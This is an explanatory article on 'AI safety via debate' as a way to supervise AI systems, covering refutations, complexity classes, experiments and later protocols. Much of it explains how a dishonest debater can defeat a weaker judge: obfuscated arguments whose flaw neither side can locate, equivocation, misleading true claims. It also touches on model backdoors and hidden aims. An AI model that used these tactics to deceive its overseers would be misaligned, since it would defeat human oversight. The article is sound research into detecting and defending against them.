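# Claims an opponent cannot cheaply refute in AI debate

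## Debate between AI systems and what it takes to refute a claim

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot find, or even check, by themselves. Two AI systems argue, and a judge weaker than either of them picks the winner. The judge is a person, or a model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI.

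The case for debate starts from the idea that supervision gets harder in stages. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and a system can learn by copying them. They can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but they can tell a good one from a bad one. At the next stage, answers have flaws too subtle for people to notice. A second system could point these out, but some of its objections may be bogus, and then someone has to show why the objection is wrong. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to decide.

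### The rules

The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

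The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the system can answer without one. The method needs debaters of roughly equal strength, so developers can play a model against a copy of itself. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other cannot refute.

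"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of Alaska and Bali, let alone of every place on Earth. The debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons it, say by switching to Hawaii, loses. A single line can be enough because Alice has an incentive to open with her best answer. If she had chosen a second-rate destination, Bob could have named a better one and won.

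In many versions of debate, only one debater makes a claim. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from AI judges, describes standard debate as a game in which Bob's only incentive is to argue that Alice is wrong. The names "claimant" and "opponent" fit that version best.

Training by debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a liar can expect to lose and training favours the truth, but if it fails for some type of statement, training rewards lies of that type. They treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting, not as a theorem about real debates.

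In their own first, small test, a neural network acting as judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the six pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of these games, or 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance. Honesty therefore had an advantage, but neither debater could fake a pixel and both saw the same image, so the liar's opponent always had the relevant evidence. In other debates, an opponent may lack it.

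### Certificates and refutations

To win against a false claim, the opponent needs to show the judge a *refutation*, which is a piece of information that lets the judge see that the claim is false. A *certificate* instead lets the judge see that a claim is true. Both must be short enough for the judge to read and check. The same piece of information can refute one claim and certify another. For example, an input that crashes a program refutes "this program never crashes" and certifies "this program sometimes crashes".

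Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require, has exact versions of these ideas. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) gives the standard definitions. The class P contains the types of yes-or-no question that a computer can answer in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps never exceeds the length of the question raised to some fixed power. The class NP contains the types of question for which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a question *x* has the answer "yes" exactly when the checking program *M*(*x*, *w*) accepts for some certificate *w* no longer than *p*(|*x*|), where |*x*| is the length of the question and *p* is a fixed polynomial.

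The class coNP consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has a short, checkable proof. In debate, a type of claim is in coNP when every false instance has a short refutation.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates NP with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 names is a certificate, and a computer can quickly check it by looking up all 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Whether a fast method exists for every problem of this sort is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

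A debater could instead claim that *no* 300 users are all friends with one another. If the claim is false, the names of 300 users who are all friends refute it, so claims of this type belong to coNP. The names fit on a few sheets of paper, but the opponent may have no hope of finding them. Membership in coNP guarantees only that a false claim has a refutation that is easy to check.

These classes describe how hard a type of question is in the worst case, as the questions grow longer. Many individual instances of a hard type are easy, and software often does well on the ones that come up in practice. This helps an opponent facing an accidental bug more than one facing a liar who gets to choose the instance. Aaronson points out that the whole field of cryptography is devoted to producing instances on which such software fails.

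### Four kinds of single claim

A *single claim* is an assertion made without a supporting argument split into steps. How an opponent can respond to a false one depends on whether a short refutation exists and what the opponent would need to obtain it.

| Kind | If the claim is false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open refutation | A short refutation exists and is easy to find | "This pixel is green", about a picture both debaters can see |
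| 2. Hidden refutation | A short refutation exists but is hard to find | "This program has no bug" |
| 3. No known short refutation | Nobody knows of a short refutation | "Some input makes this circuit output 1", when none does |
| 4. Private refutation | The refutation depends on facts that only the liar holds | "The coin I tossed out of sight came up heads" |

The pixel example comes from another game that Irving and colleagues devised, this one for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge, and each may reveal one pixel during the debate. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so letting her statement pass amounts to admitting that it is true. Because Bob plainly had the means to object, the judge can infer more from his silence than from silence about the other kinds of claim.

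The claim "This program has no bug" is different because the opponent has to search for a refutation. Both debaters can see the whole program, and if it has a bug, the opponent can refute the claim by showing the judge an input that sets the bug off. Likewise, a proof would refute the claim that no proof of a statement exists, and a backdoor (a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only on inputs carrying a secret trigger) would refute the claim that a model contains none. Such claims are often said to have "no short witness" of their falsity, which usually means that no one can find one, not that none exists. The distinction matters because an opponent with unlimited computing power would find the bug every time.

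The 2018 theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong an assumption. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that debaters in training may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists.

A proof would refute the claim "this statement has no proof", but it could be far too long for any judge to check. If the claim is false, a short refutation is guaranteed only when the claim limits the proof's length, as in "this statement has no proof of under a thousand pages". Similarly, a bug refutes the claim that a program is correct only if the judge can tell that the program's behaviour is wrong, which requires an agreed account of what the program should do.

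Claims that something is the best also have hidden refutations. Aaronson notes that no single alternative could prove that a given solution has the lowest possible cost. But a single cheaper alternative would disprove it. The claim "the cheapest plan costs exactly $1 million" can be wrong in two ways. If a cheaper plan exists, that plan refutes the claim. If every plan costs more, there may be no short way to show it, so the judge does better to ask the claimant for a plan at that price.

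A proof or refutation can be short but hard to find, as factoring shows. One example is the claim that a large number *N* has a divisor of at most *k*, other than 1 and *N* itself. If the claim is true, the divisor is a certificate. If it is false, the complete list of *N*'s prime factors, all larger than *k*, is a refutation. Both are short, but nobody knows a fast method for finding either one on an ordinary computer.

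In the circuit example, unlike the others, a short refutation may not exist. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logical gates that turns a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. Suppose a debater falsely claims that some input makes a given circuit output 1. With 100 input bits there are about 10^30 inputs, so showing the judge that a few thousand of them produce 0 proves very little. Some circuits do have a short argument that the output is always 0, but no known form of argument is short for every such circuit, and a widely held conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, implies that there isn't one.

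In this case, the judge can also ask the claimant for a certificate, an input on which the circuit outputs 1. If the claim is true, such an input exists, and the judge can check it by running the circuit once. A claimant who knows one loses little by handing it over. If the claimant has none, the judge should decide based on the burden of proof, the rule for who loses when a claim is neither proved nor refuted. A claimant may also want to keep the certificate secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies debates in which only the claimant receives the certificate, whereas in the earlier model the paper departs from, the claimant announces it at the start.

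Asking for a certificate does not always work. The claim "White can force a win from this position" has no obvious short certificate or refutation. To certify it, White would have to list a reply to every possible line of play by Black. Two debaters can still settle the claim by playing the game out, because the result shows whether it is true if both play perfectly. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect play over many rounds of debate can settle a very large class of such questions, known as PSPACE.

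Roughly, a refutation is hidden rather than private if more computing power would help the opponent find it. More computing power would not help with a coin toss that is never revealed, which Irving and colleagues remark nobody can usefully debate. A secret trigger that the liar planted in a program is a hidden refutation, even though only the liar knows it, because a long enough search of the program would find it. "I have no hidden aim" is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the opponent can inspect the speaker's workings, and on whether the aim leaves a trace there that a judge could recognise.

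Private facts may matter more than debate theory, with its emphasis on computation, suggests. Lechner and colleagues argue that AI systems' advantage over people probably comes less from raw computation than from having learned things about the world that people have not. If they are right, an opponent's ability to refute a claim depends heavily on whether it has learned the same things.

### Single claims and long arguments

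Offering an argument carries a risk that a bare assertion does not, because the opponent may attack any step. Irving and colleagues want the judge to count one exposed flaw as enough, even if the opponent leaves every other point unanswered.

In one example, Alice states how many primes there are below about a trillion. The judge cannot check this count directly, so the rules make Alice split the range in two and give a count for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob picks that half for Alice to split again. After about 40 rounds, they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. This method requires Bob to know in every round which half's count is wrong.

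If a claim comes with no steps to attack, the opponent may have to work out the right answer from scratch and then persuade the judge of it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that this seems considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes. A long argument may instead be an *obfuscated argument*, one with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

How much the steps help depends on how many of them must be wrong for the claim to fail. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie by checking one random paper from her two thirds. If Alice instead says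 that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed paper would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, Alice also loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

If Alice splits the claim "This program has no bug" into one small claim per possible input, it does badly on this measure. A single failing input would refute the whole claim, so Bob faces the same search as before. Bob could object that the argument is too sensitive, but the same objection would apply equally to an honest Alice whose program has no bug. Alice would need a better way to divide the claim, such as a proof that the program is correct. Bob would then check the lines of the proof instead of every possible input.

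## The view that an equal opponent can expose any lie

On the most optimistic view of debate, a false claim such as "this program has no bug" poses no special difficulty, because every lie has a weak point that an equally able debater can find and the rules let that debater show it to the judge. This view rests partly on a theorem about ideal debates and partly on an informal argument that people can always come to see what is wrong with a bad outcome or argument.

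### What perfect players can settle

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. If nobody debates, this program can answer only the questions in P. If Alice may send it one message, it can settle the questions in NP, because the message can be a certificate. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins only when she has a message *x* for which the judge *H* rules in her favor whatever reply *y* Bob sends. In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is "yes" when ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

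Longer debates add more layers of "there is" and "for every", and each layer probably lets the same weak judge settle more questions. When the number of messages can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is predicting a physical system over an exponential number of steps, provided that its state at any moment is small enough to write down. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof uses the earlier result that any such problem can be written as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every". Alice makes the choices for one and Bob for the other.

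"Optimal play" means that both debaters, with unlimited computing power, always make the best available move. The judge has little computing power but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle. In principle, the only limits would be the models' abilities and people's skill at training them.

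### A false count of primes

Suppose Alice says that there are 12 primes up to 32, when there are 11. In a range this small, Bob could simply list them. In a very long range, a list would be far too long for the judge, and nobody knows of a single short message that would refute a wrong count in general. Bob can still win by the halving method from the earlier prime example:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
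|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 27 |

After five halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 27 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, and Alice loses.

Alice's two counts must add up to the total she gave before, or the judge will see the mismatch. She can therefore move her error from one half to the other but can't get rid of it. If she had opened with 7 and 5, Bob would have picked the lower half instead. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a short exchange can refute a claim about a very large number of cases.

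Bob has to be able to count each range, because if he picks a half that Alice has counted correctly, she can defend it truthfully and win. If he picked halves at random, he would beat the Alice in the table only once in 32 games.

### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they must examine. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge must read in the question and transcript combined to reach the right verdict.

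The main tool is *cross-examination*. Alice writes out an entire computation, including the output of every gate in a circuit. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate's output does not follow from its inputs, and Bob points to one such gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks that step. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

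To cover all of PSPACE, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same trick on the judge. The debaters hold an ordinary debate, and then Alice writes out the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict. Bob points to a mistake in it, if there is one, and the judge checks only that. They prove that the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove the converse, that any problem a judge can decide by reading so little belongs to PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each question length.

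This can be improved only slightly. When the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, and letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three of them. For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number the judge must read at around 20. That is the minimum, since their upper bound depends on how much calculation the judge's verdict takes. If computing the verdict took *n*³ gates, their formula would still give only 63 bits.

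The protocol reduces only the judge's work. Alice may have to write an enormous transcript. Bob's part in the cross-examination is fairly easy, because he can check her gates one at a time. But he also has to find good moves in the debate before that. The proof assumes he has unlimited computing power for this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power as an open problem.

### Bad outcomes and bad arguments

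Few of the questions people would ask an AI system are written as circuits. For the others, the optimistic view needs some reason to think that an opponent can help a person see what is wrong with a bad proposal.

In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) asked whether a world could be terrible by human standards in a way that nobody could explain to a human. A full description might well be impossible, since a powerful AI could make the terrible parts too complex to describe. But Armstrong thought a trustworthy AI could always give a useful summary by naming the value that the world violates and showing how that value follows from what people care about. Human values come from humans, so it is hard to see how something could violate them in a way that no one could summarise. One commenter offered the counterexample that people can know a work of art is bad without being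 able to explain why in formal terms.

Armstrong was very sceptical that anyone could build a trustworthy AI, and Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, looked for a way to do without one. Demski calls an explanation that shows a proposal to be bad a "defeater". Training a system to produce defeaters is not enough, because it would also learn to produce clever bogus ones. Demski therefore also assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own, and so on at every level. One reason to accept this is that it is hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad if nobody could ever explain what was wrong with it.

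This version allows for a judge who makes mistakes. In the PSPACE argument, the judge has to accept claims about large computations until someone disproves them, just as the judge of the prime count accepted Alice's six primes up to 16 because Bob did not challenge them. Demski finds this strange behaviour to expect of a person. In Demski's game, the judge weighs each statement on its merits and may well believe a manipulative one, and later rounds are meant to correct the mistake. The result is weaker, however. Demski sees an argument that this game can settle problems like those in NP, but is unsure about PSPACE.

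The scoring is meant to make conceding better than lying. Debaters gain 1 point for a convincing defeater, lose 2 points when the other side convincingly defeats one of their statements, and score 0 for conceding. Ignoring later turns, a convincing lie scores 1 − 2*p* points on average, where *p* is the chance that the other debater refutes it, so lying beats conceding only if *p* is below one half.

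In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that honest arguments may also have convincing but false defeaters. If every argument has a convincing defeater, debaters can go on defeating each other indefinitely, and whoever speaks last wins. The second player might not even challenge a dishonest first player, because they would expect to lose points when a false rebuttal defeated their honest objection. Shah argued that in this worst case, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only stable way to play, since nothing in the game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones.

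Demski conceded that, for sufficiently smart players, an honest equilibrium and a dishonest one would look the same. Demski then took the much weaker position that honest defeaters may be easier to find, so training might arrive at honesty first even if false defeaters always exist. Demski supposes that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a defeater for any claim, true or false, which suggests that the method could get less reliable as the debaters get smarter.

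The two also discussed truths that no argument can establish, such as what Plato ate two days before meeting Socrates. Shah answered that the honest reply is "nobody can tell from the information we have". If a debater insists that Plato ate fish, the opponent can ask for evidence, and the debater will fail to provide it. On this reading, the optimistic view is only that debate will produce the best answer the debaters' information supports, which may not be the true one.

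### Explanations for unlikely facts

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has informally proposed a similar idea, that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, one would expect somebody to be able to explain why. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turned this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

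The conjecture is about *reversible* circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. For a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, the unlikely property is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly *e*^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445.

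Some circuits do have the property, but the obvious examples have it for a reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones. Neyman's conjecture is that there is always a reason of this sort and that someone could write it down briefly. More exactly, it posits a polynomial-time checking program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and meets two conditions:

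- Every circuit with the property has an explanation of polynomial length that the program accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, the program accepts no explanation at all.

This applies to false claims that some input to a circuit gives a particular result, which have no known short refutation. Suppose Alice falsely claims that some input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. If the conjecture is true, Bob could at least give a short explanation of why no such input should exist.

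Such an explanation would be evidence against Alice's claim but would not refute it, because the program may accept explanations for some circuits that lack the property. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The allowance for error makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful against a liar, who may get to choose the circuit. Neyman describes circuits that could fool the program. They leave their first *n* bits alone and scramble the rest, and each has about a 37% chance of having the property. The program has to accept the ones that have it, and would presumably accept many of the others, since they have the same visible structure.

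Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They identified conditions under which very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, so such a network could replace the random circuit in the original conjecture. In their view, a proof of the original conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure inside a system. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

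The no-coincidence conjecture was still open in early December 2026. An OpenAI model had just disproved another of the center's conjectures, about how well an analysis of a program's workings can estimate its average output (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*). Neyman suspects that the no-coincidence conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

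### Whether Bob would find the refutation

A proof of the conjecture would show only that short explanations exist, and Bob would still have to find one. In the exchange with Demski, Shah lists this as a separate assumption of debate. The debaters must be powerful enough to find the whole tree of arguments behind the right answer.

The prime count shows how much computation Bob may need to find a lie. For numbers of up to 300 bits, the debate lasts only about 300 rounds, and at the end the judge checks whether a single number is prime. But the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need on the order of 2^150 steps, or about 10^45, to count the primes in that range. No computer could finish that many steps, so if Bob relied on this method, he would not know which half to challenge.

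## The view that some lies are safe from an equal opponent

If Bob can't tell which half of Alice's count is wrong, the halving method fails, and Alice may get away with a lie even though Bob is just as capable as she is. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano argued that debate has this weakness in general, because a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal flaw neither side can find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Irving and others had already pointed out that the best move in a debate may take too much computation to find. From watching people debate physics, Barnes and Christiano learned that liars can also create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, and that the result looks much like honest argument.

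### Debates about physics

The experiments began at OpenAI in 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates in which two people who understood a physics problem stood in for the AI systems, and someone who did not understand it acted as judge. One debater defended the right answer and was always honest. The other defended a worse answer and could lie. Their questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems are tricky but need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.)

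The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Some of the first judges were online workers who paid too little attention, but the debates were still unreliable when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. So the researchers looked for the tactics that let liars win and changed the rules to stop them:

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
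|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Debaters list separate claims and objections, and the next round covers only one of them |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters may also argue about which answer the claims support |
| Changing what a word means partway through | A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate |
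| Returning to the same question again and again | Choosing what to discuss next costs points |
| Overstating how likely a claim is | The score depends on how accurate each debater's probabilities are |

The third tactic came up in a debate about an iceberg with air inside. The liar argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. This is true of the ice alone, but the ice and air together displaced just as much water before the air escaped. Under the new rule, the honest debater can ask a copy of the liar, taken from the moment the liar used the phrase, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy does not know which meaning will later help the liar. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer instead.

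None of these changes dealt with obfuscated arguments. Barnes came across an early example while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that water squirts farther from one pipe. Playing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules at the time, the judge had to accept an argument if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

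### Two claims about a very large number

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit (617-digit) product of two large primes from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published its factors. The challenge numbers factored so far are much smaller. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring a 270-digit one in September 2026 with the AI model Claude. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that 2,048-bit numbers were still safe in November.

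Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. Bob is honest and Alice is lying.

1. Bob says that it does. He runs a fast test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and he offers a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it reports that a number is not prime.
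2. Alice says that it does not. She picks a number *X* and makes two claims: there is no prime factor below *X*, and there is none above *X*. She chooses *X* so that the two claims seem about equally likely to be true.
3. Bob knows from his test that at least one of Alice's claims is false, but he does not know which.
4. If Bob guesses, Alice splits the claim he picked into two smaller ranges, and he has to guess again.

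If Bob could always tell which claim was false, he could factor the number. Each correct choice would roughly halve the range he had to search, and after about 2,000 choices only a factor would be left.

Each of Alice's claims is a single claim with a hidden refutation. A prime factor in the range it rules out would disprove it, but neither debater knows one. Questioning a copy of Alice would not help, because the copy doesn't know which claim is false. Alice would know if she had made the number by multiplying two primes, but she did not make it.

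Barnes and colleagues described the general form of this problem earlier. An honest debater has a good argument that some string of zeros and ones with a certain property exists, but does not know the string. The liar says there is no such string and divides the possibilities into cases. If only one string of 100 bits has the property, an honest debater who picks a half at random each time has a 1 in 2^100 chance of reaching it.

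### "There is a flaw, but I can't find it"

Bob's only reply to Alice is that one of her claims must be wrong, though he can't say which. Alice wins if the judge rules against anyone who gives this reply, on the grounds that a debater who knows of a flaw should be able to point to it. But if the judge accepts the reply, Alice can use it against Bob's proof, and against any other honest argument too long to check in full.

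A judge who checks only a few steps of a long argument will probably miss a single false one. If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge checks ten at random, the judge will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. An honest argument would pass the same check every time, so the judge would have to check most of the steps to tell the two apart reliably. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can do this doesn't need a complicated debate. Both sides could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

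The liar may need only a draw, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes was as worried about draws as about losses, because debate is useless as a training method if liars can always get a draw.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect RSA-2048 itself to cause trouble in practice. Bob could probably convince the judge that mistakes in his proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a 617-digit number. The judge would then treat Alice's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, and give little weight to Bob's failure to find a factor. The judge could also learn to distrust arguments like Alice's. The difficulty arises with arguments where the judge cannot tell how hard a mistake would be to find. Even experts cannot always tell, since mathematicians have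 sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

### How to hide an error from both debaters

Alice can build an obfuscated argument without using a famous hard problem. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending any false claim *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is false, the first assertion is wrong. If *A* is true, the second is wrong, because *F* is false. So exactly one assertion is wrong, and Bob has an even chance of picking it.

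Alice can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new statement that is as likely to be true as false. One assertion in four is wrong after two levels and one in 1,024 after ten, and Alice does not need to know which one it is.

Alice can also hide an error in a count. Suppose both debaters know the true total for a long range but can only estimate the counts for its parts until the parts are short enough to count exactly. Alice adds eight to the total and spreads the excess evenly over her estimates. Halving the range ten times produces 1,024 parts. If her estimates are good, only about eight of her final counts are wrong, so Bob has less than a 1% chance of reaching one by guessing.

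In ordinary language, Alice would use claims that an honest debater might plausibly make. Barnes and Christiano constructed such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without going through every step.

Honest arguments about the same questions were long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two of them and already had around 30 claims in each. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater on it, which they thought was probably too much to expect. They also considered whether an obfuscated argument could be recognized because it isn't the reason the debater came to believe the answer. But an honest expert may reach an answer by intuition and then have to construct a quite different argument for a layperson.

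The evidence for this view is fairly thin. Barnes said on AXRP that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and looked them over, but had not robustly shown by experiment that liars can win with them. Barnes remained pessimistic but did not expect others to be convinced. A commenter on "Debate update" asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and nobody had tested this systematically. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* draws the stronger conclusion from the same work that debates in some settings are likely to drift towards obfuscation. The physics debates show that people can run into the problem without looking for it, but not how often a trained model would, or how often it would win.

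### What limited debaters can settle

Barnes and Christiano had hoped to go beyond the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues. They could extend it to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose shortest proofs may be exponentially long, by letting debaters question earlier copies of each other. They never expected real debaters to have the unlimited computing power that both results assume, but they hoped models would have clever ways of thinking about huge problems and could spell out only the parts the judge needed to see.

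They came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, people can trust only answers to problems in the class MA. MA is like NP, except that the program checking the certificate may make random choices and has a small chance of error. It includes NP and lies within PSPACE.

The judge cannot rely on an honest debater to find a flaw in an argument too long to write out. One commenter suggested making both debaters write down their complete arguments before the debate, so that each could quote any unsupported passage in the other's. This works only if the arguments are short enough to write down, which brings debate back to MA. For the claim "this program has no bug", the judge should therefore want a reasonably short proof that the program is correct, because Bob's failure to find a bug is not enough evidence.

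Barnes and Christiano presented the limit as an analogy, but they thought it would matter in practice because much expert knowledge has no short argument to support it. Experts can often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step. They may rely on concepts that the layperson lacks and that they trust from long experience.

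AI models may have the same difficulty. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could report how well it worked on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to challenge one of the figures. But neither debater is likely to remember the results for each example, so if one figure is false, the opponent won't know which to challenge, just as Bob didn't with RSA-2048.

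### Evidence for a claim and evidence against it

Irving still regarded the problem as unsolved in August 2026. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described it without complexity theory. A model may be good at producing evidence for a claim but bad at producing the evidence against it, even when the evidence against it should decide the matter. A false claim can then win because the opponent fails to produce that evidence.

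This description covers single claims as well as long arguments. Alice can support "there is no prime factor below *X*" by listing all the methods that have failed to find one. Producing such a factor would settle the question, but no one can do so.

Irving thinks there is "a pretty good shot" that the problem affects any method in which AI models help to supervise models that people can no longer check, whether or not it uses debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists ways around obfuscated arguments as an active area of research, and researchers, including Li and colleagues, have since designed protocols that help under certain conditions. Irving's assessment was that "we don't have a good solution to this problem."

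## The view that the claimant should carry the burden of proof

Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*, and Bob can't produce one. Bob loses in the game that Barnes and Christiano worried about. A third view is that Alice should lose, because a claim should not win just because nobody refuted it. On this view, the rules should make the claimant support the claim in a form that the opponent can test.

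Researchers have built several debate protocols on this idea and proved what each can do. Their proofs treat human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that the debaters and the judge can find out what a person would say about a particular question, but not how the person arrives at the answer. The debaters' access to human judgement represents what models have learned about people during training, while the judge's access represents asking real people, which is expensive.

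### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) make the simplest demand of the claimant, Alice, who must write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to check, even if nobody would have time to check them all. The judge looks only at the step that her opponent, Bob, disputes, and Alice wins if he disputes none.

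Bob's silence is better evidence here than in a debate where Alice reveals her argument bit by bit, because he can see and check every step. For an argument of *T* steps, the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgements stays constant. More computation cannot make a false step true, so an honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

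People disagree, so in a second version Alice states the probability that a person would accept each step. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and tells Alice to pool the existing studies but leave out any with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

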